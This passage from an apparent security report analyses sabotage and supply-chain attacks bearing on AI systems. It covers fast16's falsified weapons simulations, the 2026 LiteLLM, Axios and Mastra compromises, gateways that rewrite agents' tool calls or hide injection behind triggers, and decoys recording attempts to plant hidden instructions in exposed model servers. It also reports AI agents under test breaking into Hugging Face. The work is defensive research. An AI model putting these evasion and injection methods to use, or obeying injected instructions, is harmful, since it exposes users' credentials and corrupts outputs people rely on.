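SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for the same patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more, and all were tools for precise calculation. The closest matches belonged to LS-DYNA, an American program that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. The case for PKPM looks weak because every PKPM file that SentinelOne lists with a date was compiled after the driver, some by seven years or more. The attackers cannot have worked from those files, though earlier editions may have contained the same code.

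In May 2026 Symantec, another American security company, confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a second, AUTODYN, which performs similar simulations. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of one of these programs.

In the main LS-DYNA attack, the added code first checks that the user has chosen one of three mathematical models that Symantec identifies as models for high explosives. It then waits until a certain quantity in the simulation reaches five times its starting value, and finally until the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec writes that it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion, in which explosives squeeze a nuclear weapon's core to set it off.

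Above that density, fast16 reduces the stress that the program calculates inside the material. The reduction begins at zero and grows steadily, so that at 60 grams per cubic centimetre only 1% of the true value would remain. If ρ is the density, the fraction that remains is

1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

for densities between 30 and 60. At 31.5 the program would give about 95% of the true stress, and at 33 about 90%. The gradual start avoids a sudden jump that an engineer might notice on a graph.

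Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, written before Symantec had identified the targets, lends this reading some independent support. It found the factor of five, the end point of 60 and a reference value of 19.0 in the code, and these numbers fit uranium well. Reversemode could not tell what they measured and guessed that the attackers wanted to make a material seem stronger than it was, which shows how hard the code is to interpret without knowing the simulation it was built for.

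The carrier made the false results harder to catch. It copied itself to other machines in the same facility through shared folders, using weak administrator passwords or the rights of whoever was logged in. An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer would have got the same wrong answer. The carrier spread only within the local network, which reduced the chance that an outsider would find it, and it did not install itself on machines that had any of 18 security products.

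Nobody knows how the victims interpreted their results. Physicist David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the journalist Kim Zetter that engineers would probably have seen nothing strange in values that were 1–5% too low. Zetter's Zero Day article, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, says they might have concluded that their design had failed, and wasted time and resources trying to fix it. Symantec is less certain that the errors would have gone unnoticed. When it tested the tampered program, the simulated uranium was compressed more than it should have been, and Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed that related values no longer agreed.

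The order of the rules indicates that the attackers added support for one older version of the simulation software after they had already covered a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had gone back to the older version after seeing odd results, and that the attackers found out and targeted that version too. If so, the victims knew that something was wrong but blamed the software's publisher, and the attackers would have needed steady intelligence from inside the facility.

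### Who made fast16, and against whom

The best evidence about who made fast16 comes from a leak. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools, including a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had entered. The list helped them avoid disrupting operations run by their own side or by other countries. Its entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". This shows that the NSA knew of fast16 and did not want its operators to interfere with it. It suggests that the United States or an ally made fast16, but does not establish which. Much weaker evidence comes from traces SentinelOne found of an old Unix system for tracking code changes, which the company associates with an earlier generation of government and military programmers.

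The case for Iran as the target depends entirely on the malware's code and its historical setting, because no investigator has described an infected machine in Iran or anywhere else. Zero Day reports that, according to academic publications, people in Iran were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time, and Western intelligence agencies believed the country was simulating nuclear explosions. Albright thinks the focus on uranium also points to Iran, but he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Security researcher Costin Raiu gave the Iranian theory "medium-high confidence" in WIRED's report, *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

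Antiy, a Chinese security company, has no doubt that the United States was responsible for fast16. Its *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026) praises SentinelOne's technical work but criticises the company for hinting at American involvement without stating it or discussing international law. Antiy classifies fast16 as a military attack because American military doctrine separates stealing information from manipulating it and counts manipulation as an attack. This is a fair reading of the doctrine and settles what kind of act fast16 was, but it doesn't establish that the United States carried it out.

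Antiy also argues that SentinelOne timed its report to intimidate Iran, when negotiations were close to collapse and war threatened. It points to SentinelOne's growing income from US government contracts and its executives' connections with government bodies. These facts show a possible motive, but Antiy offers no evidence that anyone in government asked for the report or chose its date. Zero Day gives a more ordinary explanation for the delay. SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade found the file in 2019 but worked out its purpose only years later, after he and a colleague used AI to help.

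Antiy's account now looks wrong on the technical details. Antiy described changes so small that they often affected only the digits after the fifth or sixth, and imagined them leading to collapsed bridges and burst dams years later. Symantec's figures, published a few weeks after Antiy's account, imply errors of several per cent or more, confined to simulations of high explosives.

Antiy has a stronger case when it disputes SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's centrifuges. The five-year gap is measured from 2010, when a security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet. But the two projects overlapped, since Stuxnet's makers had registered internet addresses for it in November 2005 and, according to Zero Day, a Dutch agent installed it at the Natanz enrichment plant in autumn 2007.

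Stuxnet, which Zero Day attributes to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that it could explain an unusual number of breakages. Iran's then president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only to problems with a "limited number" of machines (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010). Unlike Stuxnet, which used false readings to hide real damage, fast16 used them as the attack itself and needed no physical damage.

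### How far the cases carry over to AI

| Operation | Access | Aim | Time to discovery | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | False certificates and control of network traffic | Reading private email | About ten weeks from break-in to exposure | Moderate for Iran, based on the scale and location of the interception |
| Google's data-centre links, disclosed 2013 | Taps on unencrypted private lines | Collecting intelligence | Unknown; a leak revealed it | Very strong for the US and Britain, based on the NSA's own documents |
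| Great Cannon, 2015 | Equipment on China's international links | Disabling anti-censorship sites | Days | Fairly strong for China, based on network measurements |
| Notepad++, 2025 | A web hosting company | Espionage on selected users | Up to six months | Moderate for a Chinese state-sponsored group |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | The supplier's build system | Espionage | About 15 months from the first intrusion | Strong for Russia, with a formal US accusation |
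| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | A trusted volunteer position | Probably access to servers | Five weeks from the tampered release | None; a state is suspected |
| Stuxnet, from 2007 | An agent inside the plant | Damaging centrifuges | About three years | Strong for the US and Israel, without an official admission |
| Fast16, from 2005 | Unknown; then the facility's own network | Falsifying weapons simulations | About 21 years until public disclosure | Moderate for the US or an ally |

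Of these earlier attacks, the Great Cannon is the least applicable to AI systems. It could replace Baidu's scripts only because they travelled unencrypted, and the main AI services encrypt their connections. It could still alter an old, unencrypted web page that an AI agent fetches. A false certificate like those issued in the DigiNotar attack would be more useful to an attacker, who could pose as a gateway or model provider and both read and rewrite answers. Chrome exposed the DigiNotar attack because Google controlled both the browser and the website being impersonated. A ministry that connects to a model through somebody else's gateway has no similar check unless it sets one up.

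The tapping of Google's lines shows that data can be intercepted after it leaves a customer's encrypted connection, on the links between a company's own machines. A customer can't see whether a gateway or a model provider encrypts those links.

The software cases apply almost directly to AI, because agents and inference servers depend on ordinary packages and updates, and attackers targeted several suppliers of these in 2026. The Notepad++ attackers sent their update to so few people that other users could have examined their own copies and found nothing. Attackers could single out a customer of an AI company in the same way. But Freund's discovery would be hard to repeat with a hosted model, because response times can easily vary by half a second between requests.

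Fast16 is the closest precedent for sabotaging a model's answers. Attackers could in principle use the same method to alter an inference server's calculations in memory, leaving the stored weights intact. They would again have to keep up with new versions of the software, which AI companies update often, but they might hide the result more easily. An engineer with a clean copy of LS-DYNA on an isolated computer could have run the same simulation and exposed the error, whereas a language model often gives different answers to the same question even when nobody has tampered with it.

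## Attacks on AI software suppliers and gateways: case reports from 2026

Several groups attacked the makers of AI software in 2026, and the victims or outside investigators published accounts. Attackers released malicious versions of one product, LiteLLM, in March and again in October. LiteLLM is a free gateway that organisations can run on their own servers, and programmers can also build it into their own software as a package. It takes requests in one standard format and translates them for more than 100 language models, according to *Three's a Crowd*, a report by Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns.

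### LiteLLM in March

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws. Other projects can run it automatically on GitHub, choosing a version by its label. On 19 March attackers moved those labels to a malicious release, which collected passwords and keys from the machines that ran it. Snyk, which sells software security tools, traces the attack from there in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

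LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written while the investigation was still open, says the attackers probably got the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, which LiteLLM ran as a routine security check. On 24 March the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They bypassed the project's usual release process and left its public source code unchanged.

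LiteLLM version 1.82.7 carried malicious code in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code ran even if nobody opened LiteLLM. The malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to an internet address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. On the computer of a user named McMahon, the added file started a new copy of Python, which ran the file again and started another copy, until the computer ran out of memory. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings, which reached large programming forums within the hour.

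LiteLLM says that PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes, but the security company Sonatype says in *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* that they were available for at least two hours. By Sonatype's count, people and automated systems download LiteLLM about three million times a day. At a steady rate, that would be about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 250,000 in two hours, though some would have been of older, safe versions. LiteLLM's own warning covered anyone who had installed the package within a period of more than five hours.

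Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run, were not affected because the image specifies the exact version of each package. Others may have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM themselves, because some AI tools depend on it and automatically fetch the newest version.

Wiz attributed the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025. Krebs (2026) explains in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that the group plants malware in a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of those who install it, and uses them to tamper with the tools that those programmers publish. The attackers moved from Trivy to LiteLLM in one round of this cycle.

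In May, the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the French AI company Mistral's own package for connecting software to its models. LiteLLM reported the incident and assured its users that its gateway did not use Mistral's package. The attack became known as Mini Shai-Hulud, after Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that TeamPCP had used. But somebody published the source code of one version of Shai-Hulud online the same month, so the attack's resemblance to it does not establish who was responsible.

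On 26 August Australian police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, with a total of 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and were paid in cryptocurrency, according to Martin's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026). The group's code may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and the FBI said in July that some victims later faced extortion, according to Vicens's *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (2026). If the allegations are true, the case supports the view of RAND's experts that attacks through software suppliers do not require a state's resources.

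### LiteLLM in October

The October attack resulted from a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The company soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of what followed.

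The agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. To let them do this, LiteLLM had given the system a token, a digital pass that lets a program act as a particular user. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do. On 10 October an attacker used the leaked key to enter the agent system and copy the token. The token gave full control of all the company's code and bypassed the extra login check that GitHub normally requires before a sensitive change.

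That evening the attacker used short jobs on LiteLLM's build system to capture two engineers' tokens, then deleted the job records within minutes. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the timeline. The attacker also searched several other internal systems, mainly for keys to the services that supply AI models.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release system take its code from a malicious copy of the project with almost the same name. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

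A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule, but thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

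LiteLLM's own release system then "built, signed and published" the malicious version, in the company's words, so its signature was valid, as at SolarWinds. LiteLLM had introduced this system after the March attack, with isolated environments and stronger security checks. Those measures made it harder to bypass the release system, as the March attackers had done, but gave little protection against someone who could change it.

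The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it 27 minutes later, but LiteLLM became aware of the problem only shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. Customers who relied on LiteLLM's Docker images had been safe in March, but this time the attacker had infected the images too, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable". These images remained available until 14:20 because it was early morning where LiteLLM is based, and the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

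KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the malware took cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools, and the keys for model providers that LiteLLM keeps in its database. The malware again ran whenever Python started. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), reports that it could also load further code from the attacker.

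*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure does not show how many victims there were. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

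Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. The target and the theft of credentials resemble TeamPCP's attack, but many criminals use those methods, and LiteLLM does not link the two attacks in its account.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March the automated process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. Axios is a free JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the internet, and it has no special connection to AI.

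The process had access to the certificate that identifies a Mac program as OpenAI's and to credentials for notarisation, in which Apple checks a program and approves it for use on Macs. OpenAI used them for the ChatGPT desktop app, its Codex programming tools and its Atlas browser.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the process. The company hired an outside forensic firm, checked its published apps for unauthorised changes, and reviewed every approval Apple had given under the certificate. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or accessed its users' data.

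OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway because it could not rule out that the attackers had stolen it. A thief could have used it to make a counterfeit ChatGPT app look genuine. Such an app could read everything a user typed before it was encrypted, and change the answers before the user saw them, without the attackers breaching OpenAI's servers or models.

Apple's approval system allowed OpenAI to act in two stages. OpenAI first blocked new approvals under the old certificate, so that Macs would by default refuse a newly signed counterfeit app. It then gave users until 8 May to update their apps before it fully cancelled the certificate, because cancelling it at once might have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps.

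OpenAI blamed a badly configured signing process. The process selected one component by a movable label instead of a fixed version, a practice the Trivy attackers had exploited 12 days earlier. It also accepted new packages as soon as they appeared. A compulsory waiting period might have kept the malicious version out if someone else had discovered it before the period ended.

OpenAI did not say who was responsible. Microsoft (2026) later attributed the axios attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group whose activity overlaps with what other security companies call UNC1069. Microsoft dates the attack to April, slightly later than the date OpenAI gives for the malicious version running. OpenAI describes the attack as part of a wider one on the software industry, and nothing in its account suggests that the attackers had singled out the company.

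### Mastra

Microsoft's report is mainly about a June attack on Mastra, a free toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft also attributes this attack to Sapphire Sleet. The attackers took over an account with permission to publish all of Mastra's packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

The attackers added a dependency to Mastra's packages and left Mastra's own code unchanged. On 16 June they published a package called *easy-day-js*, an imitation of a popular tool for handling dates. The first version contained only the genuine tool's code, so an inspection would have found nothing harmful. About 18 hours later they published a new version with malware in it. They then released new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages, each set to require the harmless version of *easy-day-js* or a compatible newer one. Computers that installed Mastra automatically downloaded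 the newer, malicious version. SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Security* reports that 141 packages were released in 45 minutes.

The malware ran during installation, even if the programmer never used the package. It downloaded a second program that restarted whenever the user logged in and let the attackers run their own commands. This program searched for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and copied the user's browsing history. On particularly valuable machines, the attackers installed another backdoor and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the folder where they kept their tools.

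Microsoft's monitoring system recorded the malicious *easy-day-js* six minutes after it appeared, and the main Mastra package eight minutes after its release. Mastra's automated build system had published all the earlier versions of that package, but someone had published this one by hand, using an anonymous email service. Mastra's public source code also contained no change adding the new dependency.

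Two days later Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence, because the servers and methods matched the group's earlier operations. SecurityWeek repeats this attribution but offers no independent evidence. Microsoft had seen the extra backdoor and the servers behind it in earlier Sapphire Sleet campaigns. Attackers can imitate one another's methods, but this overlap is harder to explain as imitation than the use of a common type of malware would be.

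### Breaking into gateways directly

An attacker can exploit a flaw in a gateway that is reachable from the internet, without needing a malicious update. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft report from August, describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers stole credentials, set up continued access, and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' computers.

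LiteLLM disclosed several flaws in its own software in 2026. One, in the code that checks customers' keys, could let an attacker pass commands to the gateway's database. Another could let someone without a login reach the gateway's management functions, but only under three conditions. LiteLLM also found that one feature could copy customers' keys into activity logs as plain text, where administrators and some monitoring tools could read them. It released fixes, but organisations that run their own gateway have to install the fixes themselves.

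Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw. LiteLLM worries that AI agents now do this quickly, and in the autumn it decided to send fixes for its most serious flaws to a private registry before making them public. This gives organisations with access to the registry time to update, but leaves everyone else exposed for longer if an attacker has already found the flaw.

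In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. A well-resourced state could probably do the same, but it would still have to replace a published model without anyone noticing.

### What the attackers wanted

North Korea is the only state that investigators have linked to the attacks on LiteLLM, axios and Mastra, and its aim seems to have been money. Microsoft says the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet mainly steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue, and also looks for technology related to cryptocurrency trading.

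| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker sought | What else the access might have allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | TeamPCP, according to Wiz | Credentials, which the group used to attack more suppliers and extort victims | Reading or changing traffic through infected gateways |
| Axios, March | North Korea's Sapphire Sleet, according to Microsoft | Probably money, the group's usual aim | A counterfeit OpenAI app, if the certificate had been stolen |
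| LiteLLM, October | Unknown | Credentials, apparently to run AI models at the victims' expense | Reading or changing traffic through infected gateways |
| Mastra, June | North Korea's Sapphire Sleet, according to Microsoft | Cryptocurrency and access to valuable machines | Tampering with the agents that victims were building |

The published accounts of these four attacks show a state group running its own code on the machines of people who build AI agents, and in the process used to sign a leading AI company's apps. None describes anyone changing a model's weights or rewriting its answers, so they provide no example of a state altering the behaviour of a model in use. Subverting an AI system from there would take more work, but the attackers had already done much of what an intelligence agency would need to do first.

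The thefts, like the tampering by operators of some commercial gateways, also fit the expectation that criminals would attack the connections around a model rather than the model itself.

An attacker's aim can change after a break-in, and the victim may not be able to tell. The October malware could load new code at any time, so an organisation that found it on a gateway could not trust any prompt or answer since the infection. Replacing the stolen passwords would stop the thief from using them again but would not reveal whether anyone had altered an earlier answer.

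### What the case reports miss

Quiet attacks are much less likely to become public. The October attacker had access to LiteLLM's systems for 11 days before anyone outside the company raised the alarm. A researcher did so within half an hour of the attacker sending malware to everybody. If the attacker had only copied information, or had sent a tampered version to one chosen customer, LiteLLM might not have noticed. The Notepad++ attackers also chose their targets, and they kept their operation going for months.

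The March attack might also have lasted longer if the attackers had tested their malware and fixed the programming error that overloaded McMahon's computer. The published cases therefore overrepresent attackers who are careless or who need many victims to make money. A state that wanted to subvert one ministry's AI system would not need to infect thousands of strangers.

Free software is also overrepresented. Anyone can download a package from PyPI or npm and examine it, and security companies do so constantly. Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model provider's servers this way. If someone altered a model there, the public would probably hear about it only if the provider discovered the change and chose to disclose it, or if an insider leaked it.

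Victims also have reasons to play down an attack. OpenAI's conclusion that nobody altered its software comes from its own investigation, and the company has not named the forensic firm that helped. LiteLLM openly admitted failing to cancel the key and relaxing the approval rule, but it later said that some of its updates during the October investigation had been wrong or incomplete. News reports that relied on those updates may still contain the errors.

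The security companies that analyse such attacks often sell protection against them. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, makes this point about the October case, and notes that nobody knew how many systems had installed the malicious version. Microsoft's report on Mastra lists many of the company's own products that can detect the malware. A commercial interest does not make the technical findings wrong, and rival companies can check them by examining the same malicious files. Download estimates and attributions are harder to check when they depend on a company's private data.

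## Measurements of what passes between models and the outside world

Some researchers have looked for interference directly, by sending their own requests through commercial gateways to check what came back and by leaving decoy servers on the internet to record who attacked them. They found gateways rewriting tool calls and people stealing passwords from the traffic, but did not trace any of this to a state.

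### Two tests of commercial gateways

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published tests of 428 gateways, 28 of them bought through Shopify-hosted shops and two Chinese marketplaces, Taobao and Xianyu, and 400 free ones collected from public online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each gateway, connected a coding agent in a sealed test environment, and gave it ordinary programming tasks. The agent carried out every tool call the gateway returned, while the environment recorded changes to files and attempts to contact other machines. The researchers counted a gateway as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package.

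Nine gateways did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones hid it. One started only after 50 requests. The other did it only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either gateway with a few questions would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also let the gateways see login credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Someone later used cloud credentials that had passed through 17 of the free gateways, and someone emptied the wallet, which held less than $50. The thief may not have been the operator of the gateway under test, because many sellers buy their access from other resellers. A request may therefore cross several gateways, of which the customer sees only the first.

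The study found nine of its 428 gateways (2.1%) to be malicious. That is a minimum for the gateways tested, because others may have had triggers that the tests never set off. It is a poor guide to gateways in general, because the sample was not random. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out services for large companies. The study also can't show whether paid gateways are less likely to be malicious. One of the 28 paid gateways was malicious (3.6%), and even in a random sample that result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

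Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 gateways that sell access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They found candidates through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. For most of the sample, they required an English-language site that took credit cards or PayPal and asked for a deposit of no more than $15. They asked each gateway for code and installation instructions, then searched the answers for suspicious packages, web addresses and hidden commands. Automatic filters flagged about 90 of the gateways' answers, and the researchers judged all of them harmless. They confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses.

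That result puts a limit on how common injection could be. If each response has the same probability p of containing an injection, the probability of finding none is

(1 − p)^3332

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0009, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.09% of responses (about one in 1,100) contain an injection that the researchers would have recognised.

The calculation assumes that the responses are independent, which is doubtful because an operator who tampers with traffic probably does so repeatedly, and an honest one never does. If so, the study had only 20 chances to find a dishonest gateway, and finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. If 2.1% of gateways were malicious, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time.

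The two studies also gave gateways different opportunities to attack. Liu and colleagues used a working agent that carried out commands and handled passwords. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests and ran none of the commands they received. They sent each gateway well over 50 requests, so they might have caught one that waits for several requests before attacking, but not one that attacks only agents running without supervision. They say their result is compatible with the attacks found in agent settings.

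### Worse answers and unexplained charges

Wu and colleagues found other signs that customers were not getting what they had ordered. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official service usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the results suggest a link with price but do not prove one.

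Some differences were large. One gateway answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. The gateway may have substituted a cheaper model, added instructions or used different settings. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six gateways still differed from the official service, three no longer did, and two differed for the first time. When asked who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, one of those two sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that nobody had won it yet, which suggests that it was sending some requests to an older model.

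The test would usually miss a careful substitution. Wu and colleagues simulated a gateway that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their method detected this in only 4% of trials. General knowledge questions would be even less likely to catch an attacker who changed a few answers on one subject.

Four gateways returned tool calls even though the request had told the model not to make any. One gateway returned 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a harmless dummy tool the researchers had supplied. None appeared in the second round, and the official services never returned any. The gateways may simply have translated the requests badly, but an agent that relied on the gateway to respect the restriction would have carried out actions its user had ruled out.

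Five gateways also reported much longer inputs than the official service did for identical requests. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and two gateways counted 4,416. At another gateway the surplus was around 60,000. A gateway could produce such a surplus by secretly adding its own instructions to every request or by inflating the count. Roughly 3,000 words of instructions would fit in 4,400 tokens. Wu and colleagues could compare the surplus with an account balance at only one of the five gateways, which charged the customer for the extra tokens.

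Fraud or careless engineering could explain all of this without any interest in what customers ask. But if the extra tokens are hidden instructions, those gateways already change what the model reads on every request, and customers have no reason to notice unless they compare their bills with the official service's.

### What decoys attract

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily an outsider could get between users and their models. They posted an OpenAI key, as if by accident, in Chinese forums and chat groups where gateway operators meet. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could have read the traffic from at least seven coding sessions.

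They then set up decoy gateways with weak security on 20 domain names and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other gateway services began sending their customers' traffic through them. They handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 passwords and keys from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, or 91%, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an altered command would have run immediately.

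None of those users had chosen the researchers' gateways or could have known they were using them. An intelligence agency could set up the same kind of gateway at little cost and collect the traffic of whoever used it. This would be useful for gathering passwords but unreliable for targeting a particular ministry.

Other researchers have built decoys that imitate model servers. Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own machine, requires no password by default. *OllamaDrama* (2026), by Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, cites an earlier survey that found 152,137 Ollama servers reachable from the internet over about a year. The team ran four decoy Ollama servers in a commercial data centre and a university network for 84 days from late June 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

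Nearly four-fifths of the requests were only queries about which models or software version the server had. Many others contained trivial tasks, such as multiplying seven by eight, probably to check that a working model was there. Legitimate research projects also scan the internet this way, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many attackers there were.

A small share of the requests were plainly hostile. Some senders tried to read password files or install programs that mine cryptocurrency. In 29 cases, the sender tried to create a model with the same name as an official one. On a real server, this could have given later users the sender's version under a name they trusted. Other senders added hidden instructions that would make the model ask its users for bitcoin, or recruit students for a supposed "sovereign AI" research group.

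One sender, using a Russian internet provider, tried to create a model that would send users' data to an outside address. The address ended in example.com, a domain reserved for documentation, so the data could not have reached anyone. The sender was probably testing for a weakness. Still, these requests show people attempting a crude form of model subversion on live servers, where an attacker can change a model's standing instructions without touching its weights.

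*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) ran a single decoy that imitated several AI services, including a LiteLLM gateway. In eight weeks the decoy received 24,192 requests. Of these, 601 carried a program for stealing credentials, all sent to the imitation LiteLLM gateway from three addresses. The program abused a feature for testing connections to tools. On a real gateway, it would have searched for passwords and cloud keys and returned them in the gateway's ordinary reply, so a company that watched only for unexpected outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

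Three days after the program first appeared, a longer version arrived that could search more cloud systems, so somebody was still developing it. Hammouchi and Lenzini could not tell whether the same group had sent both versions, and they did not attribute the attack to anyone.

Security companies recorded similar attacks on earlier decoys. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise recorded 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 in December and January, and Techzine describes those sessions as part of a scheme to find exposed AI systems and sell access to them.

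Decoys mainly catch people who scan the whole internet for easy targets. An attacker who has already chosen a ministry or a bank as a target has no reason to visit a decoy. These decoy model servers also had no real users, so an intruder could not have altered anyone's answers.

### Traffic out of China

Team Cymru, a security company that monitors internet traffic, has measured gateways on a much larger scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies do not offer their models in China, but many people there reach the models through gateways known as transfer stations. The provider sees the gateway's address instead of the customer's. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China…*, reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these gateways in eight days of scanning and later raised the count to more than 80,000.

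Of the first 10,867 gateways, 87% ran sub2api, a free program that was also one of the two most common among the free gateways Liu and colleagues tested. If the 2.1% rate of malicious code injection they found applied to 80,000 gateways, nearly 1,700 would inject malicious code. That figure is only a guess, because nobody has tested a random sample of Team Cymru's list.

Team Cymru examined one group of 304 gateways in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, and over eight days in late August those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen gateways sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded.

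The researchers thought this imbalance could be a sign of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This is weak evidence, because ordinary coding agents resend the whole conversation at every step and so also upload far more than they download. Team Cymru could not read the prompts or answers, so it did not claim to know what the traffic was for, and its data cannot show whether any gateway altered a request.

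*Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a sample of 100 of the servers. Some seemed to serve people avoiding the regional bans, while others looked like tools for distillation. The activity that the headline calls malicious includes a good deal of rule-breaking by people who only wanted to use a chatbot. ChinaTalk reports that professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China rely on such gateways, and that logs of their conversations may now be sold for training models or for fraud.

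*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, is the strongest official statement about the Chinese government's role. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, partly through transfer stations, and say this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if the government knew that companies were copying American models, that would not show that it ran the gateways they used or changed what passed through them. The agencies also say only "likely", and they are accusing a rival country's companies of harming American ones.

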